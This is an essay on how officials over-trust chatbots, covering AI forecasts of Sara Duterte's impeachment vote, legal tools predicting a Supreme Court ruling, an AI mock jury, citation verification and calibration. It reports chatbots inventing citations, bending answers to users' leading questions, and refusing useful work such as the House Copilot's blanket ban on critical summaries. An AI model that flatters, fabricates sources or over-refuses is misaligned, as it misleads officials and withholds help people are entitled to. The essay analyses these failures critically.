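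The checks might take about two hours, with 40 minutes for the four planning policies, ten for the log and about an hour of the engineer's time. The paper needs those checks anyway, and writing them down might add 20 minutes. For an office that produces 200 such papers a year, the added time would be 67 hours, or a little under two working weeks. One congressional press secretary told the Post that AI saves her three or four hours every week, so an office could find the time to do this for papers that inform a decision. It would be absurd to do it for emails, or where the chatbot only shortened a paragraph.

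A table like this would have exposed several of the documented errors. West Midlands Police would have had to look for a source for the nonexistent match against West Ham. If the officer had left the source cell empty, the advisory group would at least have known that the claim came from Copilot and that nobody had checked it. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, the acting chairman would have learned that ChatGPT wrote the reasons for cancelling grants, and that the question it was given did not define DEI. The Australian academics would have had to find a source for each scandal that Bard described.

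The disclosure form wouldn't have caught the police's claim that 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam, which seems to have been a human mistake. It also depends on people filling it in honestly. West Midlands Police apparently hadn't authorised the use of Copilot, so whoever ran the search would have had to admit breaking a rule to complete the form. An agency that wants accurate disclosures probably has to permit ordinary uses of chatbots first.

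## Should a chatbot predict a verdict?

In May 2026 the columnist Rigoberto Tiglao asked nine chatbots whether the Senate of the Philippines would find Vice President Sara Duterte guilty at her impeachment trial. Three declined because they considered the question speculative. The other six leaned towards acquittal, but Tiglao's *Six AI platforms* (2026) reported that they had all replied she "will be acquitted". He also wrote that AI analyses, unlike those of columnists, are not biased by political or financial loyalties. The six predictions can't be checked until the Senate votes, which it plans to do on 17 December, according to Xinhua's *Philippine Senate to tentatively vote on VP Sara Duterte impeachment* (2026).

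Someone who asks about a pending case may want a forecast, a statement of the law or a decision, and people often confuse the three. In Duterte's trial, a forecast describes how senators will probably vote, and the vote will show whether it was right. A statement of the law might cover how many votes a conviction takes, which anyone can check in the constitution. A decision settles whether she is guilty, which the constitution leaves to the senators. A person might expect an acquittal because Duterte has enough friends in the Senate and still think the evidence against her is overwhelming.

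### Nine senators out of 24

The constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of all senators to convict. With 24 members, that meant 16 votes, so nine senators could prevent a conviction. All six chatbots gave 16 as the threshold, but three applied it incorrectly.

| Chatbot | Forecast | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Conviction "very unlikely" | Left out why the Senate shelved an earlier case |
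| Grok | Analysts think acquittal "highly likely" | Said that acquittal takes 16 votes |
| Perplexity | Acquittal or dismissal "somewhat more likely" | None in the arithmetic |
| Claude | Acquittal or an incomplete trial more likely | None in the arithmetic |
| Venice | Conviction unlikely | Said Duterte needed nine senators on top of those she had |
| Le Chat | Chance of conviction "very low" | Counted nine names as "7–9" |

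Grok's mistake contradicts its own conclusion. If Duterte needed 16 votes for an acquittal, the nine supporters it gave her would leave her seven short. Venice named five supporters and said she needed nine more, when four would have been enough. Le Chat concluded that prosecutors would have to win over several of her likely supporters. If everyone else voted to convict, prosecutors would have needed only one of the nine it listed, or none if she actually had seven supporters.

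A forecast can be right even if the reasoning behind it is bad, so these errors don't show that Duterte will lose. But the arithmetic was the easiest part of the answers to check, and readers had much less chance of checking the chatbots' claims about how individual senators were leaning.

ChatGPT's mistake is harder to spot because its figures were correct. In August 2025 the Senate voted 19 to 4, with one abstention, to archive an earlier impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte (Rasing, 2025, *Articles of Impeachment vs VP Sara transferred to Senate archives*). ChatGPT's answer presented the vote as a sign of strong resistance to proceeding against her, but left out that the Supreme Court had declared that impeachment unconstitutional twelve days earlier (VERA Files, 2025, *FACT CHECK*). A senator who wanted to convict Duterte could have voted to archive the case simply to comply with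 the court.

### The threshold changed in September

Le Chat dated its answer 10 May, the day before the House of Representatives impeached Duterte. It named Tito Sotto as Senate president, but Alan Peter Cayetano replaced him at about that time, according to VERA Files. Le Chat had listed Cayetano among the senators likely to support Duterte. In October prosecutors dropped three of the four charges and kept only the allegation that she had failed to declare unexplained wealth.

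The number of votes needed has changed too. Four senators have not taken part in the trial. Two are in jail, one faces an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court and one is on medical leave abroad (Hilotin, *Sara Duterte impeachment*). The Senate heard four retired Supreme Court justices on whether two-thirds must always mean 16 votes (Valderama, *Sara Duterte impeachment trial, Week 11*, 2026). On 23 September it decided, by 13 votes to 1, to count only members "capable of participating" (The Straits Times, *Philippine Senate lowers threshold to oust V-P Duterte, derail her presidential bid*, 2026). Two-thirds of the remaining 20 is 13.3, so conviction now takes 14 votes and seven senators can block it.

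The change hurts Duterte, even though the number of votes she needs for acquittal falls from nine to seven. Under the old rule, each absent senator helped her as much as a vote for acquittal, so five of the 20 senators taking part could have saved her. She now needs seven of those 20. ChatGPT, Venice and Le Chat had all counted Rodante Marcoleta and Ronald dela Rosa among her supporters, but Marcoleta is in jail and dela Rosa is the senator facing the warrant. Without them, Le Chat's list falls to seven names, which is just enough if all seven vote to acquit.

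Even the law is unsettled, since the Supreme Court dismissed three challenges to the new threshold on procedural grounds without deciding whether it is constitutional (Hilotin, *Philippine Supreme Court rejects challenges to Sara Duterte impeachment vote rule*). *16 boto, target ng prosecution sa hatol kay VP Sara* (Cantos, 2026) reports that prosecutors are aiming for 16 votes to put the result beyond dispute, because Duterte's side has a petition pending. A careful answer today would give both readings of the constitution. The chatbots could hardly have predicted this in May, but ChatGPT's claim that only "a major political earthquake" could produce 16 votes was too confident.

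### How much does agreement between chatbots prove?

Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time, whichever way the vote will go. If she predicts an acquittal, the odds of one rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If six such forecasters make their mistakes independently and all predict an acquittal, the odds rise by a factor of (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161. Starting from even odds, the chance of an acquittal would be 99.4%. If all six repeat the same press reports, five of them add nothing and the chance is 70%.

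Even a small risk that they share a source removes most of that near-certainty. Let c be the chance that all six draw on one source, with the rest of the probability on full independence. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by:

[0.7c + 0.7⁶(1 − c)] / [0.3c + 0.3⁶(1 − c)]

| Chance of a single shared source | Odds multiplied by | Chance of acquittal, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 161 | 99.4% |
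| 10% | 5.7 | 85% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 100% | 2.3 | 70% |

The fall is steep because six independent forecasters would all be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, while six copies of one forecast would all be wrong 30% of the time.

The answers show signs of a shared source. ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity all referred to analysts' views, and ChatGPT, Venice and Le Chat named the same five senators as Duterte's supporters, though those five may simply have been her best-known allies. If the chatbots were repeating political analysts' views, their answers probably reflected some of the biases that Tiglao thought chatbots avoided.

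The refusals may also have made the agreement look stronger. A chatbot might be more likely to decline when the reports it finds are evenly balanced. If so, the six that answered were the most likely to lean clearly one way.

### Three legal tools predict a Supreme Court ruling

The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) ran a better test, because it published the forecasts before the ruling and included the full prompt. The case was *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, an order that made Google identify phones near the bank. Okello Chatrie argued that the evidence was unconstitutional. Three legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and LexisNexis Protégé, received the same briefs, part of the record and the oral argument transcript, and each was asked once how the US Supreme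 Court would decide.

All three tools predicted that the court would reverse the ruling against Chatrie, two by 5 votes to 4 and one by 7 to 2. On 29 June 2026 the court set that ruling aside by 6 votes to 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment*. The tools got the direction right, but each must have misjudged at least one justice's vote.

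It is hard to judge how impressive the tools' predictions were. Fourteen of the 15 appeal judges had ruled against Chatrie, so the tools did more than repeat the lower court's decision. But the Supreme Court overturns most of the rulings it agrees to review, and the justices' questions at oral argument had probably given some hints.

The tools were less accurate about the reasons. They mostly predicted a ruling that judges must supervise more closely how police narrow down the list of phones. The Supreme Court instead ruled that obtaining the location data was a search and left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so Chatrie may still lose. If his lawyers had told him to expect a reversal, he could easily have thought he would win the whole case.

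The prompt also mixed forecasting with deciding. Each tool had to act as the justices "deciding this case", set out the governing law, predict every justice's vote and write the majority opinion. A tool could get the result right by predicting the justices well, or by deciding the case itself and happening to agree with them.

The National Law Review acknowledges that one case, with one run per tool, can't establish accuracy. A hundred cases would give a much better estimate, but if a tool got 70 right, the margin of error would still be about nine percentage points either way. Results from the Supreme Court may also not apply to ordinary courts, because the justices have left a long public record of opinions and votes, while very little may have been published about a local judge.

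### Three chatbots on a jury

On 24 October 2025 the law school at the University of North Carolina held a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jurors, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *AI jury finds teen not guilty*. The trial was based on a real one. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student who had stood behind a younger white student and given him a "menacing" stare while somebody else demanded money. Prosecutors argued that Justus's presence had helped the robber, even though he said nothing and touched nobody.

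Law students argued the case live, and the organisers turned the testimony into text for the chatbots. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok was "torn". After several rounds of discussion, all three voted not guilty because the evidence didn't show that Justus shared the robber's intent. In the real case, a judge quickly convicted the defendant, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

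The chatbots' verdict would have been wrong as a forecast of what a court would do, but it may have been the right decision. Joseph Kennedy, the professor who designed the trial, expected real courts to convict "a number of times" on these facts, but that doesn't settle whether they should. Nor does upholding the conviction on appeal, since appeals courts generally ask whether the evidence could support a conviction, not whether they would have convicted.

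The experiment is weak evidence that chatbots decide better than judges. Kennedy had defended the real teenager and wrote the fictional facts himself, so he may have unintentionally made them favour the defence. The chatbots also read each other's arguments before they agreed, so their final votes weren't independent.

The panel that followed raised wider objections, according to UNC School of Law. Eisha Jain, a law professor, argued that jurors bring life experience to a case and can refuse to convict when they think a prosecution is unjust. She doubted that an AI system would ask why the incident was a criminal matter at all. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen questioned whether language models have beliefs, which a juror seems to need in order to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Both objections apply to using a chatbot to decide a verdict rather than to predict one, since a good track record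 is enough for prediction.

### Why a chatbot might decline

A popular forecast could put pressure on a tribunal. According to Perplexity's answer about Duterte, undecided senators often follow a decisive swing in public opinion. If so, confident forecasts of an acquittal could help bring one about by making a vote to convict look pointless. Senators notice what circulates online. In June 2025 dela Rosa shared an AI-generated video of two students opposing Duterte's impeachment (Cruz, 2025, *Progressive, IT groups criticize a senator for spreading AI-generated ‘fake news’*). The risk is plausible, though the video showed made-up opinion rather than a forecast, and nobody has measured how much a forecast would sway a senator.

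A chatbot's forecast can also seem more neutral than a columnist's, even when the chatbot is repeating the columnist. Readers may mistake the forecast for a judgment on the case. A report that six AI systems predict an acquittal can sound like a report that six impartial reviewers found the evidence weak. The answers Tiglao quoted were mostly about senators' loyalties and the voting rule, and contained almost nothing about the evidence.

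### What refusal would cost

Many people need to predict how a court will rule. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty has to guess how a trial would go, and a tenant deciding whether to appeal has to guess whether it is worth the cost. Lawyers charge for that advice. If chatbots refuse to give it, people who can't afford a lawyer lose more than law firms, which can buy a specialised tool or use their own experience.

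People often publish such forecasts. In July, Robles (2026) reported in *Philippines’ impeachment showdown* that analysts had warned that shifting loyalties in the Senate could make it harder to convict Duterte. In September the pollster Cleve Arguelles saw a "strong likelihood" that prosecutors would get 16 votes, because he thought the presidential palace was pressuring her allies. President Marcos denies having any influence on the trial. Arguelles could predict a conviction without saying that Duterte deserved one. He had four more months of information than the chatbots, so a conviction wouldn't prove that he was the better forecaster. But he could lose his reputation if he is often wrong, which is one reason to trust a pollster's forecast a little more.

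The refusals also did little to restrain the coverage. Tiglao put the six forecasts in his headline and gave the three refusals one sentence. The chatbots that refused could have explained the two-thirds rule and what was still uncertain without predicting a result, but his column doesn't show whether they did.

Refusal makes more sense when the person asking will decide the case. In Duterte's trial, each senator will have 15 minutes to explain a vote, according to *Disyembre 17, botohan sa VP Sara impeachment* (Garcia, 2026). A forecast that colleagues will acquit gives a senator no reason to think Duterte innocent. But some officials do have to forecast, such as American federal judges, who sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule on a question of state law. A chatbot also usually can't tell whether it is talking to a senator or a student, so officials will mostly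 have to restrain themselves.

### A probability, with a date

Chatbots could give most people a forecast that is harder to misuse, with a probability, the reasons, the date of the information and a plain statement that the forecast is not a judgment about guilt. In May, for example, a chatbot might have put Duterte's chance of conviction at 20%. It could have explained that nine senators could block a conviction, that press reports named about nine likely supporters, and that the estimate would change if any of them were absent or changed sides. None of the six answers, as Tiglao quoted them, gave a number or separated the forecast from the question of guilt. Claude's came fairly close in other ways, since it leaned towards acquittal, gave reasons and added that much depended on the evidence.

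A forecast is much easier to score when it is a number than when it is a phrase such as "very unlikely". One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a conviction as 1 and an acquittal as 0, so lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of conviction scores 0.04 if the Senate acquits and 0.64 if it convicts. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. A single verdict is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Scores over many cases would separate a useful forecaster from one that only sounds confident.

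Giving a probability also has drawbacks. An exact figure can look more reliable than the press reports it is based on, and some readers would take a 20% chance of conviction to mean that Duterte is 80% innocent. Anyone quoting the answer can also drop the warning about guilt. Perplexity's reply included the caveat that an acquittal was "not guaranteed", but Tiglao's headline was that the Senate would acquit.

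## What else could a chatbot do to prevent misplaced deference?

American federal judges who use AI mostly use it for legal research. For that work, a chatbot would help most by citing sources the judge can open and saying when it finds none. It could also state how sure it is, resist leading questions, argue the other side and point out when a decision belongs to the official. Developers have promised most of this in some form, but have published much less about how often their models do it.

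### Cite a source that opens, or leave a gap

To make a chatbot cite real sources, developers connect it to a search tool and have it write from the documents the search returns. The model can still invent a link or a quotation, so separate software should open each cited document and check that it contains the quoted words. The software only compares text, so it can't invent a match. This check would have caught the invented quotations in Neals's opinion and the false citation of *Taylor v. Hott* in the Justice Department's brief.

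OpenAI now offers part of this for medicine. In November 2026 it released healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Legal publishers have sold comparable products for longer, but those Stanford researchers tested in 2024 still hallucinated at least 17% of the time. A good database therefore isn't enough unless something also checks the answer against it. Even with that check, a real case missing from the database would look the same as an invented one.

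When a search finds no source, the chatbot should leave the citation blank. Jeff Hancock, the expert in the Minnesota deepfake case, had written "cite" to remind himself to add references. GPT-4o replaced these reminders with references, some of them false, when it should have left them in place.

Developers can train a model to abstain by changing the scoring that now rewards guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a right one still earns one point. If a guess has a chance p of being right, it then earns on average:

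p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction for a wrong answer is three points, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right loses 2.8 points on average. Under the usual scoring, which has no deduction, it would gain 0.05.

Chatbots, at least those running on cheaper models, are still bad at abstaining. In Demir's test, even the best of six generative models picked a wrong description of a case 38% of the time when the right choice was "none of these". Too much abstention is also harmful, because a clerk who is told "no source found" about a famous precedent will soon ignore the message. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

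### Confidence that varies

A chatbot is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers can get a confidence figure by asking the model for one, by reading the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, or by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree, though this last method misses any mistake that all the answers share.

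Training can reward honest figures with the Brier score. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, its expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower is better, so the model does best by stating exactly p.

A chatbot can be perfectly calibrated without helping an official decide which answers to check. If it is right 85% of the time, it could simply attach "85%" to every answer. Suppose instead that it gives 95% to 60 answers out of 100 and 70% to the other 40, and that both figures are accurate. It still makes 15 mistakes, but 12 of them are among the 70% answers. An official with time to check 40 answers would find those 12 by checking the 70% group, compared with about six if she picked answers at random. If the chatbot had refused to answer those 40 questions, she would have lost 28 correct answers, so a stated doubt is more useful than a refusal to anyone able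 to check.

In *Ross*, ChatGPT sounded about as confident about the price of a stolen Dodge as about the dog in the hot car, so the judges could not use its tone to tell a strong answer from a weak one. A confidence figure such as "70%" is harder to interpret when the law is disputed. It could mean the chance that a court would agree with the answer or the chance that the chatbot has remembered a statute correctly, so the answer should specify which.

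A user's instructions can also lead a chatbot to leave out its doubts. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" in the February 2025 version as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. Context alone can override a guideline, while a user who wants to override the default of truthfulness has to say so, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). When Justin Fox demanded a "Yes" or "No" in under 120 characters for each humanities grant, a model could reasonably have inferred that he didn't want doubts included. An agency could prevent this by adding a confidence column that the user can't remove.

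### Leading questions and the other side

To reduce sycophancy, developers can train a model on questions that reveal a mistaken view and reward it for giving the same answer it would give to a neutral question. Several documented failures began with such questions. 3M's expert asked ChatGPT to show that the company was not at fault, and Claude changed its position on data centres after one objection from Senator Sanders.

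In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October it updated GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language", but mainly for people using ChatGPT free or on its cheap Go plan. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans didn't change, according to Releasebot. Two officials in the same office could therefore have received different amounts of flattery. Less flattery is welcome, but a less flattering model can still accept a false premise.

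A model that resists users too much is also a problem, because users are often right and sometimes have a good reason to want only one side of an argument. A lawyer, for example, may legitimately ask for the strongest argument for her client. Anthropic treats a persuasive essay written on request as a performance that doesn't breach Claude's honesty rules, though Claude may add a note explaining this. The note matters if an official puts the essay in a file, because the next reader could mistake it for the chatbot's honest assessment.

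The best opposing case is easier to produce. The software can send the question to the model again, without the first answer, and ask for the best argument for the other side. In court this adds little when both parties have lawyers, since the losing side's lawyer has already made the argument. It would be more useful in an agency where nobody speaks for the other side, as when DOGE cancelled grants without hearing from the scholars. If the software had also asked for the best reason to think the plastics project was unrelated to diversity, the spreadsheet would have shown how weak the label was.

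Adding an opposing case makes every answer longer and can make a settled question look open. The opposing case may also contain invented sources of its own. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and to represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". This sensibly leaves out settled facts, since readers don't need an argument that a football match took place when it did not.

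### Whose decision is it?

A chatbot could also separate what the law provides from what the official has to judge. Padilla asked ChatGPT whether judges should grant claims like the one before him. A better answer would have set out the legal test, then added that the judge had to use the evidence about the mother's income to assess whether the fees kept this boy from care.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a helpful passage from the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, which warns that a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment". The model may raise overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what a person would eventually decide as a decision the person has already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model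 what to do in hard cases. One such case is an official who wants a decision and has the power to make it.

A chatbot usually can't tell who is asking. If it adds "this is for the judge to decide" to every legal answer, the reminder is useless to a tenant preparing her own case, and judges learn to skip it. A court could solve this by stating in its own chatbot's standing instructions that the users are judges and clerks.

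### What have developers promised?

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

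Anthropic's constitution gives similar but more detailed guidance. Claude should express exactly as much confidence as it has, even if its view conflicts with that of an official scientific or government body. It should avoid "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that placate people or avoid controversy. It should also be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them could make their views more alike. Courts similarly worry that many judges could share one chatbot's mistakes.

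Anthropic accepts that people may trust a good AI system without checking it, as they might an encyclopedia or a doctor, if the system is reliable and their trust would change if it became unreliable. That seems the right standard for facts, but officials rarely meet the second condition because they seldom learn when an answer was wrong.

OpenAI's usage policies apply to people and are separate from the Model Spec, which applies to models. The October 2025 policies banned using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". ChatGPT continued to answer legal questions. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the change as an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* gives a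 similar interpretation.

The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. The ban on advice that requires a licence now covers people who build or offer AI tools that advise others. A judge who asks ChatGPT about a statute doesn't appear to break it, but a court that offered litigants a legal advice chatbot with no lawyer involved might. Law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval, and these presumably include an immigration agent's use-of-force report.

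The policies also forbid automating high-stakes actions in areas such as law, migration and essential government services "without human review", but they don't define review. Two people were involved between ChatGPT's labelling of the humanities grants and their cancellation, but a judge found no evidence that anyone had meaningfully reviewed the reasons. If a glance counts as review, the rule would have made no difference in that case.

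A chatbot can't enforce such a rule by itself. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an earlier version of the Model Spec that some misuse, such as spam, is hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because it depends on what people do with the text afterwards. Misplaced deference is hard to prevent for the same reason, since the model writes the same summary for a judge who will read the underlying documents as for one who won't.

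### What do the tests measure?

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of its models' behavior. Training can lag behind, miss unusual situations or teach the wrong lesson. In October the company acknowledged that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

The best published measure of that gap is *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026). It tests 225 requirements in the Spec with 596 short conversations, which Guo and Wolfe wrote with help from AI models. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

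The improvement on GPT-4o is probably real, but the scores are weak evidence about deference because they combine honesty with matters such as style and safety. The 596 conversations cover 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three each, which is far too few to measure sycophancy or calibration. The conversations were also simple and everyday, without trick questions, whereas an official's leading question can work like a trick even if she doesn't intend it. The top-scoring model was also the grader and may have favoured its own style, although people checked the grading instructions against hand-labelled responses.

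Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. OpenAI also runs more targeted tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. The most useful figures for public bodies would be simple, such as how often a model names a precedent when none exists and how often it changes a correct answer after the user disagrees. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so an agency choosing a chatbot today would need new figures.

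### The chatbot that won't criticise politicians

The US House of Representatives bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026. The House's Copilot refuses to criticise parties, politicians or political groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a reply, shared by a staff member, in which the refusal covers "writing tweets that attack Democrats, Republicans".

Copilot's refusal to write partisan attacks stops staff from using a publicly funded tool for that purpose, and it avoids an argument in the House over whether Copilot is harsher on one party. But it does very little to prevent misplaced deference, because an aide who asks for an attack on an opponent has already made up their mind and wants only the words. Aides are more likely to defer to Copilot on routine questions, such as what an earlier bill did, which it can answer. One aide uses it to write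 amendments to spending bills.

The refusal is also easy to get round, because the House has approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude too. It might also block useful work, since an aide checking a minister's or colleague's claims against the record could need a summary that is critical because the claims were false.

Still, the refusal is clear and predictable, and the House could apply the same approach to facts. Chatbots occasionally invent bills, according to the Washington Post report that the Inquirer carried. Every real bill has a number in a public record, so the House could require its chatbots to look up each bill and refuse to name any that isn't there. That would prevent more misplaced deference than the ban on attack tweets, without favoring either party.

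### A clerk asks for precedents

Suppose a clerk at an appeals court asks a chatbot whether a divorce can stand if the husband announced it in a newspaper when he could have reached his wife through her sister. An ordinary chatbot replies that courts have often set such divorces aside, and cites *Harlow v. Harlow*, *Pruitt v. Dane* and *Oakes v. Oakes*. All three names are made up for this example, but suppose the first two cases are real and the chatbot invented the third, with nothing in its answer to distinguish them.

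A safer version would begin: "I found one ruling that supports this and one that may not be relevant. I could not confirm a third." A table would follow.

| Case | Record found | Passage relied on | Left for the clerk to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harlow v. Harlow* | Yes, with a link | "He knew her sister's address and did not write." | Whether a later court overruled it |
| *Pruitt v. Dane* | Yes, with a link | None about relatives | Whether it helps at all |
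| CASE NOT FOUND | No | None | Whether to search elsewhere |

Search software fills in the second and third columns, because a model that invents a case could also invent a note confirming it. The software accepts a record only if the name, court, year and citation all match. Checking only the citation would have missed one of the invented cases in India's Buckeye Trust order, because the citation was real.

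The software also removes the name *Oakes v. Oakes*, so the clerk can't copy it into a draft by accident. If the case is real but missing from the database, she loses a lead. The software could keep the names of unconfirmed cases in a separate list so she can look them up.

Below the table, the chatbot would give the ruling it found that best supports the husband, in the same format, and note that the court must decide whether he tried hard enough to find his wife. The clerk would still have to read *Harlow*, because the quoted sentence might come from a dissent or from a summary of one side's argument. She would also have to look for contrary rulings that the search missed.

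### Won't people stop reading the warnings?

The main objection to all these signals is that people stop noticing warnings they see every day. A warning under every answer that AI can make mistakes is true, but it doesn't help an official choose which answers to check. In the earlier example, 30% of the less certain answers were wrong, compared with 5% of the others, so marking only the less certain ones would give the official a reason to check them.

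Specific signals can fail too. More than half of GPT-5's flags in Liu and colleagues' test were false alarms, and a clerk who kept finding nothing wrong would soon stop checking them. An answer with no flag may also seem safer than it is. In the same example, three of the 15 mistakes were in answers marked 95%, which hardly anyone would check.

Some indirect evidence supports specific signals. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they got immediate feedback, although they were also paid for right answers.

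Officials have also overlooked obvious signals. Bill Oliver read a chatbot's notes aloud to New Brunswick's legislature three times, and Representative Luna's office filed a summary containing the words "Claude responded:". Other people noticed both mistakes because the stray words were still there. A clerk in a hurry could just as easily paste "CASE NOT FOUND" into a draft order, but other people would probably notice that too. In the Georgia divorce case, Nimat Shahid's side had to discover that two ordinary-looking citations were fictitious. If the order had contained "CASE NOT FOUND" instead, anyone who read it could have seen the problem.
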